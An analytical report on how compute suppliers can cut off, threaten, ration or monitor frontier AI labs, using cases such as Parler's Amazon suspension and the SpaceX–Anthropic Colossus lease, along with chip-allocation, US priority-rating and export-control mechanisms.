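Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over the preceding weeks and that Parler was not reliably removing such posts. Parler went offline on schedule, about 30 hours after the warning. Its chief executive, John Matze, had said that the company avoided Amazon's proprietary tools so that it could move if necessary, and he expected to be offline for up to a week. Although the software was portable,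 few hosting companies wanted Parler as a customer, and it took five weeks to return, on 15 February, with a small host called SkySilk.

Parler also sued, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found that the contract let Amazon suspend or terminate at once if Parler was in breach, and Parler had not denied that the posts broke Amazon's rules.

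On 22 July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other office services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had put Nayara under sanctions four days earlier. Nayara said the suspension was abrupt and also shut it out of its own data, although its licences were paid up. It moved its email to the Indian company Rediff and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled. Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on Nayara, so the suspension resulted from an American supplier's reading of European law. The refinery kept running, which suggests that the suspension did less harm than losing the servers that a business runs on would have done.

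The third customer, an Israeli military intelligence unit called Unit 8200, had weeks of warning. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August and disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September. According to the *Guardian*'s sources, there was little left to withhold by then, because the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August report. They said it planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft left its other contracts with the Israeli military in place, so a supplier can evidently cut off one unit or one use and keep the rest of the customer's business.

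The length of notice and the availability of another willing provider seem to have mattered more in these cases than the law. Parler had a day's notice and almost no provider willing to host it, while Unit 8200 had seven weeks and, apparently, another provider it could use. A frontier lab would easily find companies willing to sell to it, but it needs far more computing capacity than any of these customers did.

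### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

The nearest thing to a public cutoff threat against a frontier lab concerns Anthropic and SpaceX. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic badly needed the chips. It had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had chips to spare because it had built Colossus 1 for its own Grok models, which had too few users to fill it.

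Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" in February. In May he wrote on X that he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed. He also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, pointed out that the press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

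SpaceX published the commercial terms two weeks later because it was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). On 28 May Musk gave a different account, writing that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and that the deal was a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Reuters noted that the prospectus did not mention a six-month lease. Musk added that the short term was SpaceX's idea, and that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the compute back if supply got very tight.

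The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* put the deal's value at $45 billion over three years, or $7.5 billion over six months. Both accounts of its length could have been accurate, since a contract can have a three-year term and still let either side leave much sooner.

Under the amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) that SpaceX filed on 1 June, neither side could give notice during the first three months. Adding the 90-day notice period gives about 180 days, which matches Musk's figure if he was including that period. If he meant that notice could begin only after 180 days, the two accounts still differ by about three months.

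Anthropic has since rented much more from SpaceX. By September the ceiling on its spending had reached $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised in Long's *Anthropic–SpaceX compute agreement up to $84.5 billion*. In October the ceiling was $120.5 billion. The monthly fee will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) stressed that the $120.5 billion is a maximum, which the parties can reduce or cancel.

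| Source, 2026 | Fee per month | Earliest exit for either side |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May | $1.25bn | August 2026, with notice possible at any time |
| Musk on X, 28 May | Not given | About November 2026, or about the end of January 2027 if notice comes after the 180 days |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, 1 June | $1.25bn | About early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | About $3.1bn at full delivery | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May 2027 for the other |

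The October dates come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. *Anthropic discloses SpaceX compute agreement*, published by the Chinese outlet TMTPost on 10 November 2026, describes the same 90-day exit clause. Anthropic has therefore accepted greater dependence on SpaceX in return for a longer period in which SpaceX can't give notice.

SpaceX's filing supports part of what Musk wrote. Its summary of the deal says that SpaceX may take back capacity for its own projects, which matches his remark about needing the compute. It also says that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. The summary doesn't mention harm to humanity, but SpaceX has not published the agreements, so they could contain a clause about it.

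Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can end the agreement with 90 days' notice for any reason, including Musk's opinion of Claude. A separate right to end it over harm would therefore matter mainly if it let SpaceX act before January 2027 or without the 90 days' notice.

Someone worried about dangerous AI might still welcome the clause, because Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to keep its models running, and an outsider able to cut off its compute would not share all of them. But Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new form of supply-chain risk. That would be a problem because Musk owns a competing lab and his published view of Anthropic reversed within three months.

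SpaceX's power to take back its chips is much better suited to hurting Anthropic's business than to stopping a particular model. Anthropic would still have its model weights and its other suppliers, and a single copy of a model runs on a few dozen chips. A harmful model could therefore stay online while Anthropic lost the capacity to serve millions of ordinary customers.

A court could also interrupt the supply against both companies' wishes. In July, plaintiffs asked a court to shut down gas turbines that power Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer data centre, where Anthropic also rents capacity. They argued that SpaceX was running the turbines without the required permits. TMTPost's *SpaceX's Colossus data centre faces shutdown order* described a shutdown order as likely, though the court might give SpaceX time to comply.

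### Whether 90 days is long enough

Parler needed ordinary servers, which hundreds of companies rent out. If Anthropic were cut off, it would have to replace about 325,000 GPUs, the number given in SpaceX's June filing, and Anthropic's contract has grown since then.

If SpaceX cut off its compute, Anthropic could not build a replacement within the 90 days' notice SpaceX would have to give. SpaceX reports that it brought the first cluster of Colossus online in 122 days, inside an existing factory, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91. It presents these builds as exceptional and puts the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt site at about two years.

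The remaining option is to rent existing capacity. In May, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that frontier compute was so scarce that it could easily find other customers for the chips. The same scarcity would make it hard for Anthropic to find other chips.

Anthropic has more capacity on the way. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that it expects to pay about $45.8 billion for longer-term compute in the year to September 2027, compared with roughly $37 billion a year for SpaceX compute at the full rate. But Anthropic ordered that capacity at least partly to grow, and using new chips to replace lost ones would stop that growth for a while. The $213.8 billion of commitments that may never come due falls almost entirely after September 2027, and SpaceX could give notice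 nine months before then.

Chips are also less interchangeable than they appear from the totals. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If SpaceX couldn't combine its own sites for training, a tenant that needed replacement compute quickly could not expect to combine scattered clusters from several clouds into one training system.

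Inference is easier to move because each copy of a model runs separately, so a lab can spread the copies over whatever chips it finds. Most of the compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX was meant to serve Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, so a cutoff would probably affect them first. When Anthropic got the chips in May, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding product and removed the lower limits at peak hours. If it lost the chips, it could restore the old limits, or it could take chips from research, which would spare customers but set back its next model.

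Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX is expensive and Anthropic intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If that's right, the danger to Anthropic depends mostly on timing, since losing SpaceX in April 2027 would hurt but losing it in 2029 might hardly matter.

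A simple formula captures this:

months without replacement = time to replace − notice

When a supplier cuts off a lab, the gap in supply is the time the lab needs to replace the supplier minus the notice it gets. If the result is negative, the lab will have moved before the cutoff takes effect. A hypothetical lab that needs eight months and gets three months' notice has a gap of five months. It can close the gap by preparing to move faster or by negotiating longer notice. Suspension is more dangerous than termination because a supplier can suspend service without notice, and replacing it takes just as long.

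### What a cutoff would cost the supplier

The most obvious restraint on a supplier is the revenue it would lose by cutting off a lab. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did. SpaceX's AI unit made its first profit that quarter. SpaceX has already paid for the data centres, so cutting Anthropic off would save it little more than the cost of electricity and a small staff, and most of the lost rent would be lost profit.

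In its reply to the SEC, SpaceX described its position very differently. It argued that its business was not "substantially dependent" on the agreements, since it could re-rent the chips or use them itself, and either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". A company in that position could drop Anthropic without losing much money. But SpaceX had a legal reason to make this argument, because it would have had to file the contracts if its business were substantially dependent on them. It also wrote the letter on 1 June, before the monthly fee more than doubled.

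SpaceX's losses from cutting off Anthropic would depend on how quickly it could find another tenant. Each month the capacity sat idle would mean $3.1 billion in lost payments. Google already pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, and few other companies could take over Anthropic's entire share. Grok could use some of the capacity, but it previously had too few users to fill Colossus 1. SpaceX therefore probably overstated how easily it could replace Anthropic, though it might be right in a severe compute shortage.

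A supplier that has invested in a lab also has a financial reason not to cut it off. For example, a cutoff serious enough to damage Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's large stake in it. This protects a lab best in a dispute over money. It protects less if the supplier thinks a rival product is worth more than its stake, or if a government orders the cutoff.

Lawsuits have been a weak restraint on suppliers so far. Parler lost its request for an injunction after eleven days offline and stayed down for several more weeks. Microsoft restored Nayara's services after Nayara went to court, but without a ruling, so it is unclear whether the petition, the publicity or a second look at the sanctions was the reason. A lab with a good claim might eventually win damages, but Amazon's standard terms generally cap these at what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months.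 That is a large sum for a frontier lab, but it might still be less than the harm.

A lab can bargain for better remedies. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google may end its contract with SpaceX, or take fewer chips at a lower fee, if SpaceX misses the September delivery date. Those remedies cover late delivery. To protect chips it already uses, a lab needs other terms, such as long notice or a guaranteed period of continued service.

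Reputation may matter more to a new cloud provider than to an established one. SpaceX told investors that it expected to sign more contracts like Anthropic's, and potential customers will notice how it treats its largest one. Amazon had millions of customers when it suspended Parler, and most of them had no reason to think they would be next. Other AI labs would have more reason to worry if SpaceX cut off Anthropic, especially over a standard as vague as harm to humanity.

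A cutoff is still possible despite these restraints. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, gave the SpaceX deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. This was one investor's guess, made before the deal grew. But his concern is reasonable, because the restraints depend on the supplier weighing the consequences of a cutoff, and one person controls SpaceX.

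### Threats that a supplier never carries out

A supplier can get what it wants without cutting anyone off, provided the lab thinks it might. Suppose a lab would lose L dollars in a cutoff and puts the chance that a refusal leads to one at p. If it cares only about expected cost, it will give in to any demand that costs it less than

p × L

If each month of the invented lab's five-month gap would cost it $1 billion, L is $5 billion. Even if the lab sees only a 10% chance that the supplier will carry out its threat, it should be willing to give up $500 million to avoid the risk. Many things a supplier might ask for would cost less, such as a delayed product launch, a better price or silence on some public issue. If the lab gives in, the supplier doesn't lose revenue or reputation.

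A supplier's threat to cut off a lab's compute works only if the lab believes it, and the losses the supplier would take make it less believable. SpaceX told the SEC in a letter that it could easily replace Anthropic. It wrote the letter to avoid filing some contracts, but the statement would also make a threat to drop Anthropic believable.

There is little evidence on whether such threats work. Amazon reported violent posts to Parler, but Parler still didn't moderate to Amazon's satisfaction, perhaps because it didn't expect to lose its servers over them. If the *Guardian*'s sources are right, Unit 8200 responded to press reports and a review by Microsoft by moving its data elsewhere instead of changing what it did. A supplier that threatens too early may only prompt its customer to leave.

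After Musk's posts in May, Anthropic rented more from SpaceX, obtained a longer period without notice and signed large contracts with other suppliers. It seems to have taken the risk seriously and found it tolerable. Nothing public shows that Anthropic changed its models or policies to please him, but this is weak evidence that it didn't, because a lab that dropped a plan because its supplier might object would have good reason not to disclose it.

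A supplier could also use this pressure to improve safety by requiring every lab that rents from it to test its models before release. A lab facing a $5 billion loss would probably comply. It would have the same reason to comply with a demand meant to favour the supplier's own lab, so it matters who sets the conditions and whether anyone can appeal.

Musk applied his condition to AI companies in general, writing that SpaceX would provide compute to those "taking the right steps" to make sure that AI is good for humanity. Google and the start-up Reflection AI also rent from SpaceX, and the public doesn't know whether their contracts include such a condition. If they do, Musk could judge three competitors of his own lab by a standard he has never published.

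## How scarce chips and data-centre capacity are allocated among labs

A supplier can also hold a lab back by delivering its next chips late or selling them to somebody else. It doesn't have to cut the lab off, threaten to do so, announce a decision or break a contract. The lab keeps the chips it already has and its customers notice nothing, but its rivals keep growing, and within a year it can be far behind them.

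This power exists only while buyers want more compute than suppliers can deliver. If there were chips to spare, a lab that one supplier turned away would go to another.

### How severe the shortage is

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August 2026 that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's revenue would double the next year. Nvidia expected growth of only about 70%, because its suppliers could not keep up. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts on average expect revenue of $411 billion in the current fiscal year. Doubling that would give $822 billion and 70% growth would give $699 billion, so Nvidia could fill about 85% of what its customers want.

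The shortage would be mild if every customer got 85% of the chips it wanted, but Nvidia doesn't have to divide the supply evenly. If it filled three quarters of the demand in full, the remaining customers would get 40% of what they wanted.

Customers may have padded their forecasts, as buyers often do when they expect to get only part of an order. But resellers described real delays, sometimes of up to a year. One told Martin that Supermicro, which had bought stock in advance at its own risk, could ship certain models in about two weeks, when other brands quoted 12 to 16 weeks for a system.

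Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The estimates are very rough. The newest Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, and demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges overlap, so demand may already have passed supply. The difference in growth rates suggests that a shortage is coming, but it is weaker evidence that one had arrived by May.

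There is also some evidence of a surplus. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia's prices had driven even major cloud providers to look elsewhere, just as the company was about to receive an "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, reportedly responded by financing more purchases by smaller cloud providers. Some commentators inferred that Nvidia had made chips look scarcer than they were to keep prices high. This is speculation, though Nvidia's statements about the shortage did serve its interests.

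The long waits and sold-out memory makers suggest that the shortage in 2026 is real. It may not last, since people in the industry are already asking whether there will be a glut in 2027. In a real shortage, a lab that is waiting for chips can get more only if another customer gets fewer. If Nvidia is instead holding out for a high price, the lab may just need more money.

### How suppliers choose between customers

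Suppliers ration chips partly by price, and prices have risen. They also favour customers who commit early and for a long time, because they want customers who will still be buying in five years and need somebody to share the cost of new factories and data centres.

Labs usually owe minimum payments for cloud capacity, as Anthropic does to the three big clouds, although Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the clouds deliver it. Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Its commitments to buy cloud compute came to at least $475 billion, about 44 times as much.

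Few labs can find investors willing to back a gamble of that size, so rationing by long contract favours labs that are already large. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that start-ups reselling compute rented from clouds are finding it harder to get enough capacity, and that some have started to buy chips instead.

Memory makers also sell their output far in advance. SK hynix told investors in October 2025 that it had already sold all its memory production for 2026. That month OpenAI signed letters of intent with SK hynix and Samsung for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. The letters were non-binding, but OpenAI was trying to secure a component that its chip suppliers would normally buy. Suppliers seldom rank their customers openly, but Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand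 so that it could better supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

Nvidia reserves components on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in a single quarter. Memory that Nvidia has reserved isn't available to AMD, Google or Amazon, so Nvidia's orders can delay a lab that uses none of its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also asked TSMC for more wafers in person when he visited in November 2025. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed the request but would not say how many.

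Suppliers can also use investment to choose which companies grow. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity that the GPU cloud CoreWeave could not sell to others, in a deal with an initial value of $6.3 billion. The guarantee makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow money, much of which it spends on Nvidia chips. Competitors may find this kind of financing harder to copy than the chips themselves. *Nvidia underwrites its own demand* (Liang, 2026) reports on a discussion in which the investor Gavin Baker described the strategy of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a formidable defence against competitors.

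Nvidia also invests in labs directly. It announced in September 2025 that it would invest in OpenAI, and in November it promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. After the OpenAI announcement, it told Reuters that every customer would remain a top priority, with or without an equity stake. That can't be literally true in a shortage, and outsiders can't check how Nvidia treats its customers because it does not publish who gets which chips and when.

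Some allocation decisions are left to individual judgement. Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia's chips are divided among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. The best-documented change to the queue came from a customer. In June 2024 CNBC published extracts from Nvidia emails showing that Elon Musk had redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to his social network X, which delayed Tesla's delivery by months. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on. He ran both companies, so this was not a case of a supplier punishing a customer, but Tesla's other shareholders learned of the change only because someone leaked the emails.

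Evidence that Nvidia punishes disloyal customers is much weaker. Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that customers had to pay Nvidia a year in advance and feared longer waits if it learned they were talking to competitors. Ross was a competitor describing other people's fears, and Nvidia has said it allocates chips fairly. But the fear could influence customers even if it is unfounded.

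### Suppliers that also need the compute themselves

According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". This doesn't show that any of them has done so, because companies list many possible problems in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if those problems occur.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in January 2026 that the company gave new capacity first to its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its research and development teams. Customers of Azure, its cloud, got the rest. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

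Hood was describing Azure customers in general. A frontier lab with a negotiated contract presumably has delivery dates that Microsoft must meet. Its place in the queue therefore matters most when it needs more capacity than it contracted for, as Anthropic did in 2026. A lab that can get only its contracted minimum during a boom loses customers to a rival whose parent company owns the data centre.

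Google's position is the most delicate because it both designs the chips and rents them out. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to about 2 million H100s. That is twice the previous quarter's total, and more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's other businesses, its cloud customers and Anthropic all want these chips.

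A company can reasonably use its own machines first. But this becomes a problem when a funder or regulator counts Google DeepMind and Anthropic as two separate attempts to build safe AI, because in a severe shortage Google may be deciding how fast Anthropic can grow.

### What a lab loses if it gets no new chips

Suppose a lab keeps all its chips but gets no more, while its competitors' compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years its size relative to theirs, as a fraction of what it was at the start, is

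relative size = g⁻ᵗ

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, if a lab's capacity stayed fixed, its share of the world total would fall to 47% of its starting value after six months and to 22% after a year.

Other measures of growth give slower declines:

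| What is growing | g | After six months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capacity to run agents | 4.6 | 47% | 22% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4 | 50% | 25% |
| World capacity to produce tokens, model size fixed | 3.4 | 54% | 29% |
| World compute, measured in raw operations | 2.6 | 62% | 38% |

The 4.6 figure is higher than the 2.6 because new chips' performance at running agents has improved faster than their raw speed. The higher figure suits a lab that mostly serves agents to customers. For a lab that mostly trains models, 2.6 is probably closer, unless its rivals are growing faster than the world as a whole, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2025.

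The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate, and Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. It also assumes that the lab's old chips don't break, that it gets nothing from any other supplier, and that its software improves as fast as everyone else's. If the lab learns to run its models twice as efficiently and its rivals don't, it makes up about five and a half months of lost growth at the 4.6-fold rate.

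Comparing the labs' compute at the end of the year also exaggerates how much work the lab has missed, because it starts the year level with its rivals. Over the whole year it would have about 42% as much compute as a rival growing 4.6-fold, or 60% as much as one growing 2.6-fold. The shortfall might hardly affect a lab that needs one large training run early in the year, but it would do great harm to one that needs to have the most compute in December.

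In practice a supplier is more likely to delay a lab's chips than to refuse them. If a lab always gets the same chips as its rivals but d years later, its compute settles at g⁻ᵈ times theirs, where g is the factor by which their compute grows each year. If that growth is fourfold, a three-month delay would leave the lab with 71% of its rivals' compute. The lab's own compute would still grow fourfold a year, so the delay might not look like a problem from inside the lab.

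A cutoff can remove half of a lab's compute in minutes. Denying the lab new chips takes about five and a half months to halve its relative size if compute grows 4.6-fold a year, and nearly nine months if it grows 2.6-fold. The lab can use those months to look for other suppliers if it realises what is happening.

But the damage from a denial is harder to undo. A lab gets its old chips back when a supplier ends a cutoff, but after a year-long denial ends, a lab that grows at the same rate as the other labs stays at 22% of their size. To catch up, it has to grow faster, which means getting more than its usual share of scarce chips.

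Denying a lab new chips has some advantages as a way to slow it down for safety. Hospitals and businesses could keep using the lab's existing models, and a mistaken denial would do little harm if officials reversed it within a few weeks. If officials denied new chips to every lab at once, none would fall behind the others, which would remove one of the main reasons labs give for not slowing down. But a denial would do nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, and better software would let labs keep making progress on the chips they have.

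Denying a lab chips or data-centre capacity draws no complaints from users, and an official can blame the shortage. This also makes a denial useful to a supplier or official who wants to help a friend. A denial meant as a safety measure therefore needs a published order with reasons, so that people can tell it apart from favouritism.

### How the US government can move an order to the front

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US government change the order in which companies serve their customers. Under Title I, the president can require a company to give priority to contracts that he considers necessary for national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. It covers services as well as goods, so it could apply to both cloud capacity and chips.

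The government does this by rating an order either DO or DX. A DX order comes before a DO order, and both come before any unrated order. With few exceptions, a company that receives a rated order must accept it, and may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It must reschedule other customers' orders if it can't otherwise deliver on time. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers for the parts it needs. Wilful disobedience can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

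Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to ship in a month, 40,000 to lab A and 60,000 to lab B, and a defence contractor then places a rated order for 30,000. Nvidia has to fill that order first, but the rating doesn't determine which lab should wait. Nvidia could take the chips from both labs in proportion, or take all 30,000 from A, leaving it with 10,000. The Act protects companies from damages when obeying a rated order makes them late for other customers, so A might have no claim even if Nvidia chose it for a bad reason.

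Rated orders are routine in the defence industry, where the Pentagon places roughly 300,000 a year, but they occasionally harm companies that have done nothing wrong and have no dispute with the government. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease. Its contract manufacturer, Catalent, had cancelled Horizon's production slots to make room for rated orders of Covid-19 vaccine. Horizon could not resume supply until the following spring.

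The government also has a stronger power to decide who gets a scarce material. To use it in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting normal supply. The government has rarely used this power since the Korean War.

Neither power reaches very far up the chip supply chain. A rating binds companies in the United States, including TSMC's factories in Arizona, but has no legal force over TSMC in Taiwan or SK hynix in South Korea. It could change who gets Nvidia's finished chips much more easily than it could increase their number.

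Title I is also temporary. The renewal Congress passed in 2018 expired on 30 September 2025, so any order since then has depended on Congress extending the Act again.

### Putting American buyers first

Some members of Congress have tried to give American customers priority over Chinese ones. Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Under the bill, companies seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have had to certify that American buyers had the first chance to buy the chips, that no American orders were waiting and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms.

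In October 2025 the Senate passed a proposal to give American chip buyers priority over Chinese competitors, as part of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December. Nvidia opposed the proposal, saying that its sales abroad did not deprive American customers of chips. Microsoft and Amazon would both have gained priority, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they supported it. The proposal would not have helped a small American lab waiting behind them, because it did not rank American buyers against each other.

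The Commerce Department adopted a similar idea in January 2026, when it began considering licences for China-bound exports of Nvidia's H200 (a more capable successor to the H100) and comparable chips. An exporter must certify that American supply is sufficient and that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American customers. The rule also caps exports of each chip to China at half the number sold in the United States.

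The condition about factory capacity will be hard to check, because TSMC could use the same production line for several chips, and someone has to guess which it would have made without the Chinese order. Nvidia knows much more about this than the officials who receive its certificate.

Export rules can also delay customers they weren't meant to target. Rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. They also cover data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks* relays a Nikkei Asia report that Nvidia responded by telling its manufacturing partners to stop all server shipments. Orders Nvidia had already approved reportedly need another review, which usually takes eight weeks or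 more.

The report relies on documents, emails and unnamed people, and its account of a halt to all shipments is only days old. If it is right, and using the 2.6-fold annual growth rate, a lab whose orders alone are delayed by eight weeks would fall to about 86% of its former size relative to its rivals. If every lab waits equally long, none gains on another, though labs that use Google's TPUs would avoid Nvidia's review.

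### How Chinese authorities steer chip supply

Chinese labs have far less compute to divide than American labs. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, apparently to create demand for domestic ones. They have done so mostly through private instructions, so the evidence varies widely in quality.

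On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door.

In September the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the same regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Huang said he was disappointed, which fits the report but doesn't confirm the instruction. In November Reuters, also citing unnamed sources, reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed. The government had not published any such rule.

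The H200 shows how hard it is for outsiders to track these instructions. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that customs officers had orders not to let the chip in, and about two weeks later that China had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. In February Nvidia told investors it had earned nothing from H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would allow any imports. Officials may have changed their minds, or attached conditions that buyers could not meet. Either way, the labs had no published rule to plan around.

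The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that shortages had become so severe that the Chinese government was influencing who received the output of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and giving Huawei priority. The report cited people familiar with the matter and had no official confirmation. If it is accurate, other Chinese chip designers and the labs that use their chips have to wait behind Huawei.

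DeepSeek is the clearest example of how such steering might delay a lab. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the training kept failing for technical reasons. According to the report, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, and the model missed its planned launch in May. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and labs miss launch dates for many reasons. The account is plausible, though, because moving a large training run to an unfamiliar chip is difficult even when a lab chooses to do it.

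Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek are competitors with different owners, but the same Chinese officials can tell all three which chips to buy. While an American lab that Nvidia gives low priority can try Google or Amazon, a Chinese lab that officials steer away from Nvidia would need to find chips outside those officials' control.

Some companies in China seem to have obtained smuggled chips. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. Smuggling gets around American export controls and probably Chinese purchasing instructions too, but a lab that relies on it can't sign a long-term contract for future deliveries.

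## What a compute supplier can see of a lab's work

To sell computing to a lab, a cloud company has to know whom to bill, how many chips to set aside and whether its machines are working. From this information, it can often tell when the lab is training a large model and roughly how much compute the run takes. It can't tell what the model is for or how it behaves unless it reads the lab's code and data or tests the model.

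### From the invoice to the weights

*Governing Through the Cloud* groups a supplier's records by how close they come to the lab's work. The table below follows that grouping and makes some of the inferences explicit.

| What the supplier holds | What it can infer | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, contracts, the places staff log in from | Who the customer is and how much capacity it expects to need | Who really owns a shell company |
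| Type, number and location of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer can have used, and when | Whether the compute went into one model or twenty |
| Power draw, traffic between machines, how busy the chips are | Whether the customer is training or serving a model, and when a run starts and stops | What the model is learning, and for what purpose |
| Stored data, code and weights | Nearly everything, if the supplier can read them | Anything at all, if the lab has encrypted them and kept the key |

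A supplier learns more about Anthropic from its contracts than from a customer check, since Anthropic's identity is already well known. A company due to deliver chips to Anthropic in 2028 knows roughly how large the lab hopes to be by then.

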